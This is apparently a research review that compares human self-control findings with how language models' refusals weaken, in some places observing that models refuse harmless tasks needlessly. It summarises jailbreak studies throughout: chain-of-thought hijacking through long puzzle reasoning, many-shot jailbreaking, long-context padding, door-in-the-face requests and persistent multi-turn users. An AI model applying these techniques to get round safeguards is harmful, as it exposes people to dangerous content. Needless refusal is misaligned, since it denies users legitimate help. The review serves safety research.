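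Strengthening the refusal signal seems to be enough to restore refusals in some languages but not in others. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) found that, among languages in which the model already refused reliably, a refusal direction from one worked in the others. Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, extended the test to three more languages with Qwen2.5-14B. The model complied with 4.9% of harmful requests in English and 92.0% in the worst of the new languages. Adding the English refusal direction reduced compliance from 24% to 1% in one new language, but only from 88% to 41% and from 92% to 43% in the other two.

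Ivanova also found that activity for harmful and harmless requests overlapped heavily in the worst languages. This result and that of Aziz and colleagues may both be right, though they seem to conflict. Aziz and colleagues measured the difference along one direction, and two groups can differ clearly along one direction even when they overlap overall. The two studies also used different sets of languages.

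Together, these results support the prediction that models fail to refuse more often when harm is hard to notice, and they suggest that cue strength is not the only cause. They don't rule out inhibition failures. Aziz and colleagues built a classifier from the harm signal, adjusted it with 64 examples per language, and added the harmfulness direction whenever the classifier labelled a request harmful. This raised the average refusal rate for harmful requests in low-resource languages to 67.2%. In Gemma, 93.7% of the remaining failures were harmful requests that the classifier had labelled harmless. In Qwen, 67.8% were requests that it had correctly labelled harmful, but the model did not refuse them even with the direction added.

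Qwen's failures could mean that the added signal did not trigger a refusal or that a compliant answer outweighed it. The base model's log-odds would help distinguish these explanations and test the assumption that the tendency to answer is weak in these languages. The base model's training data probably contains few refusals in these languages too, so its preference for complying could be as strong as in English.

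## Distracting text and long reasoning as load

In some languages, refusals fail because a harmful request produces only a weak signal of harm. Other text in the context might also weaken that signal. People are more easily distracted when they have to keep something else in mind, which psychologists call *load*. For a language model, the nearest equivalents are irrelevant text in the prompt and the reasoning it writes before answering.

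### Load on working memory

*Working memory* is the small store in which people keep information for a few seconds while they use it. *Domain-Specific Control of Selective Attention* describes a 2001 experiment by Jan de Fockert and colleagues in which people kept digits in memory while they tried to ignore distracting faces. The faces interfered more when the memory task was harder. Nilli Lavie and colleagues extended this work in 2004. According to their *load theory*, as *Auditory selective attention under working memory load* summarises it, a demanding memory task uses up the resources people need to stay focused on what matters, so they attend more to distractors.

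*Working memory load and distraction*, a 2014 experiment with 12 people, found that distractors that called for the wrong response slowed people down more when the memory task put a heavier load on cognitive control. The heavier load mainly made the distractors harder to ignore, since it barely changed the average response time, which was 513 milliseconds under low load and 525 under high load.

But load can also reduce distraction. Kim, Kim and Chun showed this in 2005 with versions of the Stroop task, as reported in the 2013 review *Beyond perceptual load and dilution*. Keeping letters in memory made the ink colour interfere more when people responded to the word's meaning, but made the word interfere less when they responded to the colour. Remembering locations had no effect in either case.

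The usual explanation is that the letters compete with reading, which hurts performance when people need to read the word but helps when the word is a distractor. *Temporal dynamics analysis reveals that concurrent working memory load eliminates the Stroop effect* (2025) reports that load can eliminate Stroop interference when it competes with reading the distracting word. Brain recordings in that experiment suggested that people still perceived the word normally, but that it prompted a response less strongly.

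*Expectancy-Based Strategic Processes Are Influenced by Spatial Working Memory Load* calls this the *specialised load account*. The account does not explain Lavie and de Fockert's finding that remembering digits made people more easily distracted by an odd colour, since digits and colours have little in common. *Semantic Stroop interference is modulated by the availability of executive resources* (2024) describes conflicting results on whether load increases Stroop interference.

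Under load theory, any demanding material should make a model refuse less often. The specialised account predicts this only for material that competes with recognising the harm or applying the safety rule. Material that competes with the harmful answer should make refusals more frequent, and unrelated material should make little difference. Applying the specialised account to a language model takes some guesswork, because people process words and locations partly separately, while a model receives both as text.

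### A refusal signal that fades

In *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking*, Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2025) measured what happens to the refusal signal when a model reasons at length about something harmless. They worked mainly with Qwen3-14B, an open reasoning model.

1. They computed a refusal direction by the same subtraction that Arditi and colleagues had used. Removing it raised the share of harmful requests that the model answered from 11% to 91%. Adding it lowered the share of harmless requests that the model answered from 94% to 1%.
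2. They placed the same puzzle before every request and cut off the model's reasoning about it at six lengths, from about 1,000 to 47,000 tokens.
3. At the last token before the model continued, they measured how strongly its activity pointed along the refusal direction.

For harmful requests, the signal weakened as the reasoning grew longer, especially in the later layers. It also weakened for harmful requests in disguised wording, but hardly changed for harmless requests. GPT-OSS-20B showed a similar pattern. The researchers call this *refusal dilution*, and their attack based on it got harmful answers from four commercial reasoning models for 94 to 100% of test requests.

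Harmless requests have a weak refusal signal to begin with, so it has little room to fall. Zhao and colleagues are therefore wrong to infer from its stability that the decline is specific to safety. The model's activity may have carried less information of every kind about a request 47,000 tokens earlier. Researchers could test this by tracking something unrelated to safety, such as whether the request concerned cooking or travel, and seeing whether that signal also fades.

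Zhao and colleagues also measured attention. An attention head gives each earlier token a weight, which determines how much information the head takes from that token. The researchers divided the weight on the harmful request by the weight on the puzzle's text in the prompt. This ratio fell as the reasoning grew from 1,000 to 4,000 tokens, especially in layers 15 to 35.

The ratio of attention on the request to attention on the puzzle is more informative than the share on the request alone. Added text reduces the attention on both by the same proportion, which leaves the ratio unchanged. A falling ratio therefore means that the heads gave the request less weight relative to the puzzle. This is unsurprising in a model that is solving the puzzle, but it does resemble one task drawing resources away from another.

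Some of these heads contribute to refusal. Zhao and colleagues identified the 60 heads whose attention shifted most with length. Switching off six of them weakened the refusal signal more than switching off six random heads. The experiment doesn't show that the shift in attention accounts for the whole decline at 47,000 tokens.

A logic puzzle has nothing to do with recognising harm, so these results fit load theory better than the specialised account. But nobody compared the puzzle with undemanding text of the same length. If thousands of tokens of repetitive filler weakened the signal just as much, the cause would be length or distance, and the comparison with human load would not hold.

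A smaller test measured the behaviour of another open model, s1-32B. It complied with 27% of 100 harmful requests when its reasoning was cut to a short placeholder, 51% when it reasoned as usual and 80% when the prompt encouraged longer reasoning. The test had no separate puzzle, so the extra reasoning could have led the model towards complying rather than distracting it from the harm. The prompt for longer reasoning may also have affected compliance by itself.

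### Words a model must not mention

Load can also make an attempt to suppress a thought backfire, as Daniel Wegner and colleagues described in 1993. In 1987 they had reported that people told not to think of a white bear could end up thinking of it more. One explanation is that people have to keep the thought in mind to check that they are avoiding it. Deming Wang and colleagues published a meta-analysis of research on these *ironic effects* in 2020.

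Two studies looked for the same effect in language models. *Don't Think of the White Bear* (Mann, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) tested nine open models, from GPT-2 Small to GPT-OSS-20B, on about 5,000 prompts. Each prompt gave a topic, told the model not to mention a certain word, and continued with up to 1,024 tokens of other text. The study then measured the probability of the forbidden word.

They report a rebound in nearly all the models, but this depends on how they define one:

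rebound = log₂ p(word after this much text) − average log₂ p(word after the longest texts)

The rebound is measured in bits, and each bit represents a doubling of probability. If a model gives "bear" a probability of 1 in 32 straight after the instruction and 1 in 1,024 after a long text, the rebound is 5 bits. But models tend to repeat words they have just read, and "bear" might become less probable in the same way after an instruction to write about bears, so this measure cannot distinguish a failed prohibition from the effect of mentioning the word.

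Mann and colleagues also had a neutral condition without the instruction, but removing "do not mention bear" also removes the word "bear". The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of forbidding the word from the effect of mentioning it. They would also have needed a prompt that mentions the word without forbidding it.

The timing of the rebound also contradicts the human effect, in which suppression fails more under heavy load. Mann and colleagues say that longer distracting texts strengthen the rebound, but by their own definition it averages zero after the longest texts. In 26 of the 27 combinations of model and text type, it had fallen to half its peak within the first quarter of the range of lengths. The forbidden word was therefore most probable when there was little load.

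They also switched off individual attention heads in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Of more than 1,000 heads, 15 to 20 accounted for most of the effect, and some raised the forbidden word's probability while others lowered it. Deng and colleagues found similarly opposed heads for refusals. But the heads that raise the word's probability may just copy words from the context, whether or not the prompt forbids them.

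Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026) included the missing condition in *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*. They gave Llama-3.1-8B prompts on 17 concepts, such as weapons, fraud and white bears. For each setting, such as a description of the Arctic, one prompt left the concept out, another asked the model to include it, and a third told the model not to mention it. The researchers trained simple classifiers to detect the concept in the model's internal activity, with scores from 0 to 1.

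Overall, the concept was easiest to detect when the prompt asked for it, somewhat harder when the prompt prohibited it, and much harder when the prompt left it out. Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B-IT showed the same order when the prohibition described the concept without naming it. In people, the strongest form of the white-bear effect makes a forbidden thought more accessible than one they are free to express. Ramnauth and Scassellati say their results do not consistently support an effect that strong.

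At some layers, the classifier's average score was about the same whether the prompt prohibited a concept or requested it. In the layer where prohibiting the concept made the most difference, the average score was 0.16 without the concept, 0.79 when the prompt prohibited it and 0.76 when the prompt requested it. This is what one would expect if the classifier mostly detected the word in the prompt.

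Ramnauth and Scassellati report that 10% of answers mentioned the concept when the prompt left it out, and none did when the prompt prohibited it. But they excluded answers that broke the prohibition from their analyses of suppression, so the true rate under prohibition may be above zero. Answers given under the prohibition were still slightly closer in meaning to the concept than answers to prompts that left it out, by 0.012 on the paper's similarity scale. For example, a model told not to mention self-harm often wrote about crisis management and psychiatric care.

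A prohibited concept therefore stays active in a model, which fits an account where control works by supporting a different answer rather than erasing the forbidden one. But this continued activation is not an ironic effect, and the study did not vary load. A proper test would combine the two designs by requesting or prohibiting the same word and adding either a short or a long text. If load has an ironic effect, the prohibited word should become more probable relative to the requested one as load grows.

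### Related and unrelated distractors

Gema and colleagues provide the best evidence on whether the kind of load matters. When they reran the Inverse Scaling Prize tasks, longer reasoning mostly helped or made no difference, but their own tasks gave different results.

In the main task, which is very easy, the prompt says that you have, say, an apple and an orange, and asks how many fruits you have. The answer is always 2. Between the statement and the question, the researchers inserted one to five distractors. Some were made-up statements about probabilities, and others were Python code that suggested another way of counting.

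With little or no reasoning, Claude Opus 4 almost always answered the questions with probabilities correctly. As its reasoning grew longer, its accuracy fell to between 85 and 90%, and to about 80% on the questions with Python code. In one case, a model first worked out that a board game and a video game make two games. It then tried to use the 13% from one of the distractors, multiplied 13 by 2 and answered 26.

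Gema and colleagues repeated the test with distractors about AI alignment, cognitive biases and philosophy. Accuracy stayed near perfect at every reasoning length, never dropping by more than about 2 percentage points. This seems to fit the specialised load account, since philosophy, unlike numbers and code, does not compete with a counting task.

However, the line between related and unrelated text is not always clear. The paper calls the Python code out-of-domain in its main results but in-domain in its appendix. Related text also did not hurt performance on school arithmetic problems that included irrelevant sentences about the same people and topics. Those sentences were simple, whereas the probabilities seemed to call for a calculation. A distractor may therefore need to suggest another task, as a colour word suggests reading, rather than just share the question's subject.

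The other models did not all behave like Claude Opus 4. When the researchers varied the reasoning setting of OpenAI's o3, it stayed accurate on the questions with probabilities and did better on the Python version with more reasoning. DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from 70% to 30% with five probability distractors, but only in a second comparison, where the researchers drew five answers to each question and ranked them by length. In that comparison, confusion could have caused the long reasoning rather than resulted from it. Claude Opus 4 is the clearer case because its accuracy fell in both comparisons.

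In a further version, the question imitated a famous paradox, such as the one about how many people must be in a room before two are likely to share a birthday, but asked only how many rooms there were. Models often recognised the paradox and tried to solve it. Adding distractors tended to raise accuracy when the researchers set the reasoning length, especially for o3, apparently because the distractors made the paradox harder to recognise. Kim, Kim and Chun found the same in people, who were less distracted when the load competed with the distractor.

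Claude Opus 4 gave the right answer despite each of these distractors when it answered at once, but it made errors when it reasoned about them. In the human experiments, load came from a second task that people had to perform, whereas here the model's attempts to use the irrelevant text became the second task.

In another task, models had to predict students' grades from their habits. Without reasoning, Claude Opus 4 relied mostly on hours of study, the best predictor. With more reasoning, it gave more weight to sleep and stress, and its predictions got worse. Showing the model a few examples of other students with their actual grades largely prevented this.

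### When more reasoning makes models safer

OpenAI researchers had reached a more favourable conclusion about long reasoning. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) attacked o1-preview and o1-mini while varying how much the models reasoned. They did not train the models to resist these attacks.

Reasoning helped most when the rule was clear. In one test, the models had to solve arithmetic problems and ignore a marked passage written to make them give a particular wrong answer. As reasoning increased, the attacks' success rate usually fell towards zero. In some cases it first rose, probably because the models needed some reasoning to follow the attacker's instructions.

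For harmful requests, more reasoning helped the models resist a set of 35 known jailbreaks. But it made little difference when another model could reword the requests freely. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this to their scoring, because a reworded request for general information may not break any rule, even if the answer would also help with the original purpose.

They also had 40 people try to get o1-preview to break rules on four kinds of harmful content, without knowing how much the model was reasoning. Participants needed an average of 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest of five reasoning levels, about 16 at the middle three, and 22.6 at the highest. When the researchers tried the successful prompts at other levels, the prompts worked 36% of the time at the lowest level and 19% at the highest. Each average number of attempts comes from only 20 successes, but the results are direct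 evidence that reasoning can strengthen real refusals.

At every level but the lowest, attacks on the same models succeeded more often when the reasoning was in the longest 5% than when it was of median length. Zaremba and colleagues describe some of these models as stuck in unproductive loops. The extra length may again have been a symptom rather than a cause, but the result shows that raising the average amount of reasoning can help even if the longest chains are the least reliable.

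Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, ran similar tests on open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. They varied the length of the reasoning from 100 to 16,000 tokens by ending it early or prompting the model to go on. With the longest reasoning rather than the shortest, QwQ-32B more often ignored an unrelated instruction hidden in a document (about 75% of the time, up from 35%) and more often kept a secret (about 80%, up from 60%). Refusals of harmful requests hardly changed, and Qwen3-8B refused about 70% at every length.

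The prompts probably explain the difference. For the hidden instructions, the prompt included a rule against following any other instructions in the document, so longer reasoning gave the models more chance to notice and apply it. The prompts for the harmful requests had no clear safety rule, so the models had to rely on their training. Wu and colleagues suggest instead that harmful requests are too ambiguous for more reasoning to help. Both explanations fit the results, and adding a clear safety rule to the prompts for harmful requests would help distinguish them.

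Wu and colleagues also checked the reasoning itself. Longer reasoning more often contained material the model was supposed to avoid, including parts of the hidden instructions, but the final answers stayed as safe or became safer. A model can therefore bring up a competing instruction in its reasoning without following it, as a person can read a colour word and still name the ink's colour.

*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) proposes that the benefit varies between models because extra reasoning helps more when the parts of an attack resemble the model's training data. Models that are already robust would therefore gain the most. If so, reasoning helps a model apply a rule it can already use to more cases, but it can't make up for safety training that never covered the situation.

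### Training models to reason about safety

More recent studies weaken the case that reasoning by itself improves the choice between refusing and complying. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (Ri, Panigrahi and Arora, 2026) compared the usual answers of four open reasoning models with and without reasoning, on 2,500 harmful requests and 2,885 harmless ones that a model might refuse by mistake.

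Reasoning did not change the outcome for between 70 and 97% of the requests. Where it did, no model improved on both kinds of request. Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think and Phi-4-Reasoning became more compliant, while GPT-OSS-20B refused more. Forcing the models to reason beyond their natural stopping point did not help.

These results suggest that reasoning mostly shifted a model's general tendency to refuse. They would be hard to explain if reasoning steadily strengthened control or steadily added load. Ri and colleagues also found that they could usually predict the outcome from the model's internal activity before any visible reasoning, which agrees with evidence that refusal is set early in many models.

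Training a model to reason about safety rules can do more than switching reasoning on. In the comparison by Nguyen and colleagues, this training made Gemma much safer with almost no needless refusals. But when Ri and colleagues tested several other methods, these mainly made models refuse more requests, including harmless ones.

*Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) found that one earlier method gave little protection and another caused many needless refusals. Its own method, which encourages the model to decide about safety before it reasons, balanced these two problems better, so safe behaviour does not always require a model to deliberate first.

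Safety training may also fail to cover harm that a model has to work out for itself. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) tested two safety-trained versions of a 7-billion-parameter model on harmful goals within long texts. Both versions always responded safely when the text stated the goal outright, but did so less reliably when they had to assemble it from fragments. The length of the text alone did not prevent refusals here. The models failed more often when recognising the harm took more work, which is closer to what the specialised account predicts.

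*Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) found that when the reasoning of four models turned harmful, the answer usually did too, although most of their reasoning stayed safe. This pattern looks more like a harmful answer that has already started than like an effect of load.

### Why attention is not working memory

Reasoning acts as control when the model uses it to bring a relevant rule into the context and apply that rule to the request, but it acts as load when the model pursues another task or tries to use material it should ignore. The same chain of reasoning can do both, and its length alone does not determine its effect.

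The comparison with human load is weakest on capacity. New items can push old ones out of a person's working memory, but a standard language model stores activity for every token in its context, and each attention head can draw on all of it. Adding 47,000 tokens therefore does not delete the request if everything fits in the context.

The heads do have to divide their attention, however, because each head's weights add up to one. A head gives every earlier token a score, and the weight is proportional to e raised to that score. If a request has m tokens, the other text has n, and each request token scores d higher than each of the others, then

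share of attention on the request = m·e^d / (m·e^d + n)

The table shows this share for an invented request of 50 tokens.

| Score advantage of the request (d) | With 1,000 other tokens | With 47,000 other tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.8% | 0.1% |
| 5 | 88% | 14% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 96% |

If a head scores the request only moderately higher than the rest, a long text can draw most of the head's attention away from the request, but even 47,000 tokens make little difference when the gap in scores is large enough. So there is no fixed number of items beyond which a model must lose track of a request, and training could in principle teach it to score harmful requests higher. In Qwen3-14B, however, the heads that Zhao and colleagues studied came to favour the puzzle instead.

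Because of this difference, a model that has stopped attending to a request may only need a cue to look back at it, while people who have forgotten an instruction need to hear it again. Any-Depth Alignment used a marker as such a cue after long harmful answers, and refusals returned even though the marker repeated neither the request nor the rule. Researchers could insert the same marker after 47,000 tokens of puzzle reasoning. If the refusal signal returned to full strength, that would mean the long reasoning had left the model's knowledge of the harm intact and only kept the model from using it.

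## Long conversations and the fatigue comparison

Cognitive load impairs self-control while people are doing another task. Fatigue would impair it afterwards, because earlier effort had left them with less capacity for it. The human evidence for this kind of fatigue is far weaker than the evidence for Stroop interference or for the race between going and stopping, so fatigue is an uncertain comparison for the way chatbots' safeguards can weaken during long conversations.

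### Does self-control run out?

In 1998, Roy Baumeister and colleagues introduced the term *ego depletion* for the idea that people have a limited store of self-control that runs low with use. *Again, No Evidence for or Against the Existence of Ego Depletion* (Englert and Bertrams, 2021) describes the usual experiment. One group starts with a task that requires self-control, such as naming the ink colour of words that spell a different colour, while another group does an easy version. Both groups then do a second self-control task. If the store has run low, the first group should do worse on it.

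Early results supported the idea. According to *Understanding Performance Decrements in a Letter-Canceling Task*, a 2010 meta-analysis by Martin Hagger and colleagues covered 198 tests from 83 studies. *Ego Depletion in Real-Time* gives the average effect as 0.62 standard deviations. At that size, the average person in the depleted group would do worse than about 73% of the other group.

However, small studies that find no effect often go unpublished. When Evan Carter and Michael McCullough corrected for this, the depletion effect fell to about zero, as Hagger and Chatzisarantis (2016) acknowledge in *Misguided Effort with Elusive Implications*. *Cognitive Reserve?*, a 2024 review, reports that one correction reversed the effect's direction. A later meta-analysis that included unpublished studies found a reliable effect only on standardised test scores. Another, limited to the Stroop task,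 found little evidence of depletion.

Large replications then failed to find the effect. In 2016, 23 laboratories tested 2,141 people and found an average effect of 0.04 standard deviations. In 2021, Kathleen Vohs and colleagues reported an average effect of 0.06 in 3,531 people from 36 laboratories. *No Evidence of the Ego-Depletion Effect across Task Characteristics and Individual Differences* (Lurquin, Michaelson and colleagues, 2016) also reported no effect with another popular task, in which people control their attention while watching a video.

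Dang (2016), in *A Multilab Preregistered Replication of the Ego-Depletion Effect*, objected that the 2016 replication may have tested the effect of a hard task rather than of inhibition. In the original version of its first task, people got used to crossing out every letter *e* in a text, then had to follow rules that overrode this habit. The replication gave them complicated rules without first building up the habit. Englert and Bertrams argue that the 2021 test did not settle the matter either. Still, any effect is probably much smaller than it seemed in 2010, and it is a poor basis for predictions about language models.

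Two other kinds of tiredness, from long periods of watching and from lack of sleep, are much better established. In the 1940s, Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer for up to two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed more jumps after the first half hour. Loss of sleep also makes people miss signals and respond late. In both cases people become less alert, which can happen even if earlier acts of self-control don't weaken later ones.

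### When conflicts are rare

Practice with conflict has a more dependable effect. In 1979, Gordon Logan and Jane Zbrodoff showed people the word ABOVE or BELOW, placed above or below a central point. When mismatches between word and position were rare, they slowed people down. When most trials were mismatches, people responded faster to them than to matching trials, evidently because they had learned to expect mismatches.

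People are also more likely to fail to stop when stop signals are rare, in large part because they no longer slow down to wait for a signal. In the data that best fit the race model, Bissett and colleagues found no reliable change in the stopping process itself. So the effect comes mainly from expectation, and a language model could well form expectations from the text of a conversation.

### What a conversation can change

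A model computes every token in a conversation with the same weights, but applies them to a longer text each time. A fresh copy of the model given the same text would compute the same probabilities, apart from tiny rounding differences. Earlier refusals can therefore affect later ones only through the text they add to the conversation.

In the formula for reward training, the earlier conversation is part of the request x. That conversation can change the base model's preference for complying, or change the reward gap by making the harm easier or harder to notice.

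The table shows how refusals of a new harmful request should change under each of three accounts, compared with refusals of the same request at the start of a conversation.

| Earlier conversation | Depletion | Fatigue from length | Rarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral text | No change | Fewer refusals | No change |
| Harmless requests, all answered | No change | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
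| Harmful requests, all refused | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals | More refusals |

### After a refusal

The depletion and rarity explanations predict opposite effects after a refusal, and Yang, Hong and colleagues (2026) test these predictions directly in *Same Request, Different Boundary*. They gave eight models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and three versions of GPT-5.6, 50 real cybersecurity questions that could serve either a defender or an attacker. Each model received every question on its own and after an invented history in which the assistant had twice refused or twice answered the same question. In a smaller test with 20 questions, the researchers made the histories equally long and added one in which the assistant had answered something unrelated. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the model fully complied.

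| Earlier conversation | Main test (400 cases) | Histories of equal length (160 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75.3 | |
| Same question, refused | 57.8 | 41.9 |
| Same question, answered | 81.0 | 76.9 |
| Unrelated question, answered | | 67.5 |

Refusals made further refusals more likely, contrary to what depletion predicts. The models still complied with 397 of 400 clearly harmless requests after a refusal, so they had not become cautious about everything. Consistency probably explains much of the result, because the earlier question was identical to the last one. A longer run of refusals on different subjects would match the human experiments more closely.

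Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, found that some models, like people, are more likely to grant a small request after refusing a large one. The small request was for a negative opinion about a type of institution, and the large one was for an extreme version of the same thing. Claude Opus 5 answered the small request 29.3% of the time when asked directly and 65.8% of the time after refusing the large one.

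Depletion doesn't explain this pattern, despite the resemblance. If it did, refusing an unrelated request would have led to just as much compliance as refusing a related one, but it led to less on all nine models that Jordan tested. Three models, among them GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro, also complied less after refusing the large request than when asked directly. Some models seem to have treated the smaller request as a reasonable compromise, and others as more of what they had just refused.

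### Many examples of compliance

*Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known case of a long context overcoming refusals. The method places invented dialogues before a harmful request, and in each dialogue an assistant answers a question it should have refused. On Claude 2.0, the method did not work at all with 5 dialogues, but with 256 it worked consistently on several kinds of harmful request.

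The probability of a harmful answer rose in a regular way with the number of examples, n:

average of −log P(harmful answer) = C · n^(−α) + K

This is a power law. C sets how improbable the answer is with a single example, α sets how quickly further examples raise its probability, and K is the improbability that remains after very many examples. Suppose C is 16 nats, α is 0.5 and K is zero. With one example, the harmful answer has a probability of about 1 in 9 million. The probability rises to 1.8% (4 nats) with 16 examples and 37% (1 nat) with 256.

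Larger versions of Claude 2.0 needed fewer examples, and their α was higher. Anil and colleagues found similar power laws when models learned harmless tasks from examples in the prompt. The attack therefore seems to use a general ability to pick up patterns, which improves with size. On Memo Trap, by contrast, larger models did worse, relying more on text memorised in training and less on the prompt.

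Safety training raised C but left α about the same. In the invented example, doubling C raises the number of examples needed to reach 37% from 256 to 1,024. Training on this specific attack had the same limited effect. Taken literally, the fitted curves imply that the protection from training, measured in nats, shrinks as examples accumulate. The bonus in the formula for reward training stays constant. The two don't clearly conflict, because that formula describes the odds of refusing and these curves describe the probability of particular harmful answers.

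The topics of the examples mattered as well as their number. Examples about discrimination alone did not get Claude 2.0 to help with deception, but a mixture from many categories other than deception worked as well as examples about deception. The selection view explains this easily, since an assistant that answers harmful questions of every kind will probably answer the next one too.

Many-shot jailbreaking is only loosely related to the human rarity effect. When stop signals are rare, most trials give people no reason to stop. In a many-shot prompt, every example contains a request that the assistant should refuse, but the assistant in the example complies, which gives the model a pattern to imitate.

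Many-shot jailbreaking still works on small open models but much less on larger commercial ones. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025) reproduced the power law in Llama 3.1 8B. *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (Chen, Zhang et al., 2026) reports attack success rates of 63.5% for that model and 39.5% for Qwen2.5-7B, but only about 10 to 12% for GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and DeepSeek-V3. The paper is inconsistent about how many examples produced some of these figures. It also tested models from 2024 and 2025, so its results are weak evidence about the leading models of late 2026. Attacks that steered a conversation over several turns succeeded much more often, at rates of 46% and 89% against GPT-4o on the same set of requests.

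Chen and colleagues also found that one example of a refusal could undo the effect of many examples of compliance. Placing it after the final request reduced attack success in Llama from 63.5% to 4.2%, with hardly any increase in needless refusals, whereas placing it at the start of the prompt reduced the rate only to 58.0%. The strong effect after the final request is unsurprising, because the model was continuing a text that had just included a refusal. But recovery this easy should be expected of a system that depends on its most recent text, not of an exhausted one.

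### Length without harmful content

When Anil and colleagues added examples of compliance, they also made the prompt longer. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, tried to separate the effects of length and examples in open Llama and Qwen models. They filled up to 128,000 tokens with harmful questions and answers, harmless ones, ordinary prose or meaningless text. Harmless questions and answers raised attack success about as much as harmful ones, and often more in the Llama models. Meaningless text also raised it. When they varied the number of examples within a fixed length, the number mattered less than the length.

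All these prompts also contained an instruction designed to get the model to misbehave. With an ordinary instruction, the models mostly resisted, even with harmful examples. Length may therefore have made an existing attack more effective without being enough to cause failures by itself.

In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) left out such instructions. They gave models harmful tasks to carry out with software tools, and added padding of up to 200,000 tokens, made up of random tokens, fiction, encyclopaedia articles or descriptions of other tasks. With random tokens, GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate rose from about 5% to about 40%. Grok 4 Fast's fell from about 80% to half that according to the paper's results section, or to about 10% according to its abstract. GPT-5 refused most tasks at every length tested.

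If long conversations caused fatigue, refusal rates should fall in all of the models. The changes in refusal rates may not concern safety, because the models also got worse at harmless tasks. GPT-4.1-nano's score on these tasks fell from 80% to 40%, and Grok 4 Fast's fell to zero. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) found a similar problem with questions based on a false assumption. Claude Haiku declined to answer 0% of these questions with a short context and 89.6% with a context of 128,000 tokens. A model may decline simply because it has lost track of its task.

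The content of filler text can affect whether a model refuses, even when the filler is harmless. In *Jailbreaking in the Haystack* (Shah, Wu and colleagues, 2025), harmless filler on the same topic as the request weakened refusals far more than unrelated filler did.

The important case for the rarity explanation is a series of harmless requests that the model answers. Kim and colleagues' harmless examples fit the prediction, but much of the meaningless text had a similar effect, so the answered requests can't be the whole cause. Jordan found that a single harmless question had the opposite effect, lowering compliance with the later request on all nine models by an average of 17.8 percentage points. In one of Yang and colleagues' tests, a discussion that worked through a task step by step also reduced full compliance, from 74.2% to 57.2%. More than half of the new refusals referred to the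 earlier discussion, compared with about 5% of the answers that still complied. The earlier conversation may have provided more evidence that the request was harmful.

The rarity effect transfers less well than one might expect, given that models adjust to the text before a request. A run of easy requests doesn't reliably make them less likely to refuse.

### Conversations with a persistent user

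In *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025), OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards can become less reliable in long interactions. For example, ChatGPT may correctly suggest a hotline when a user first mentions suicide, but after many messages it might give an answer that violates its safeguards. OpenAI wrote that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade", but the weights don't change during a conversation, so it would be more accurate to say that the training has less influence on the answers as the text accumulates.

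In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, Salmani and Lewis (2026) measured such a decline. They tested GPT-OSS-20B, Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma-4-26B on two harmful requests, one medical and one about weapons. A second copy of each model played a user who kept pursuing the request. Llama Guard classified every reply as safe or unsafe, and the table gives the percentage it classified as safe.

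| Model and request | First reply | Sixth reply | Fifty-first reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, medical | 90 | 46 | 28 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, weapons | 100 | 55 | 38 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, medical | 100 | 43 | 22 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, weapons | 100 | 61 | 44 |
| Gemma-4-26B, medical | 85 | 38 | 15 |
| Gemma-4-26B, weapons | 100 | 52 | 36 |

In every row, at least two thirds of the decline had happened by the sixth reply. A slow loss of control would have spread the decline more evenly over the conversation. The figures are rates per reply, so they did not fall merely because the user had more chances to succeed. In some stretches, the user's messages became safer while the model's replies got worse, which suggests that the earlier exchange affected those replies.

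However, Salmani and Lewis cannot separate the possible causes, because as a conversation grew longer, the user also repeated the harmful goal and more unsafe replies accumulated. A single classifier produced all the ratings and may have missed harm in the user's more indirect messages.

Other declines happened too quickly for conversation length to plausibly explain them. In *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a test of medical safety in Japanese, the median safety score fell from 9.5 to 5.5 over three turns.

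OpenAI has since improved its models' behaviour in long conversations. In October 2025, *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* described an update to GPT-5, and The Decoder reported OpenAI's finding that the model was more than 95% reliable in longer, difficult conversations. Later, OpenAI gave its models short summaries of earlier safety concerns, which improved GPT-5.5 Instant's safe responses by 39% in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 52% in cases of harm to others. The summaries help by putting relevant information back into the context, much as Any-Depth Alignment restored refusals by inserting a marker.

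### Drift away from the Assistant

A long conversation can also change which character the model seems to be playing. According to *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026), researchers found in 2024 that LLaMA-2-70B drifted from its assigned character within eight rounds of talking to itself. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) describes their suggested explanation, that the model attends less to its first instruction as more text follows it, which would make the drift an effect of length.

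In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) found that a conversation's subject mattered more than its length. They tracked the positions of three open models with 27 to 70 billion parameters on the Assistant axis as the models talked with a simulated user for up to 15 turns. There were 100 conversations on each of four subjects. The models stayed close to the Assistant when they helped with code or writing, but drifted away in therapy-like conversations and discussions about the nature of AI, even though these conversations weren't any longer.

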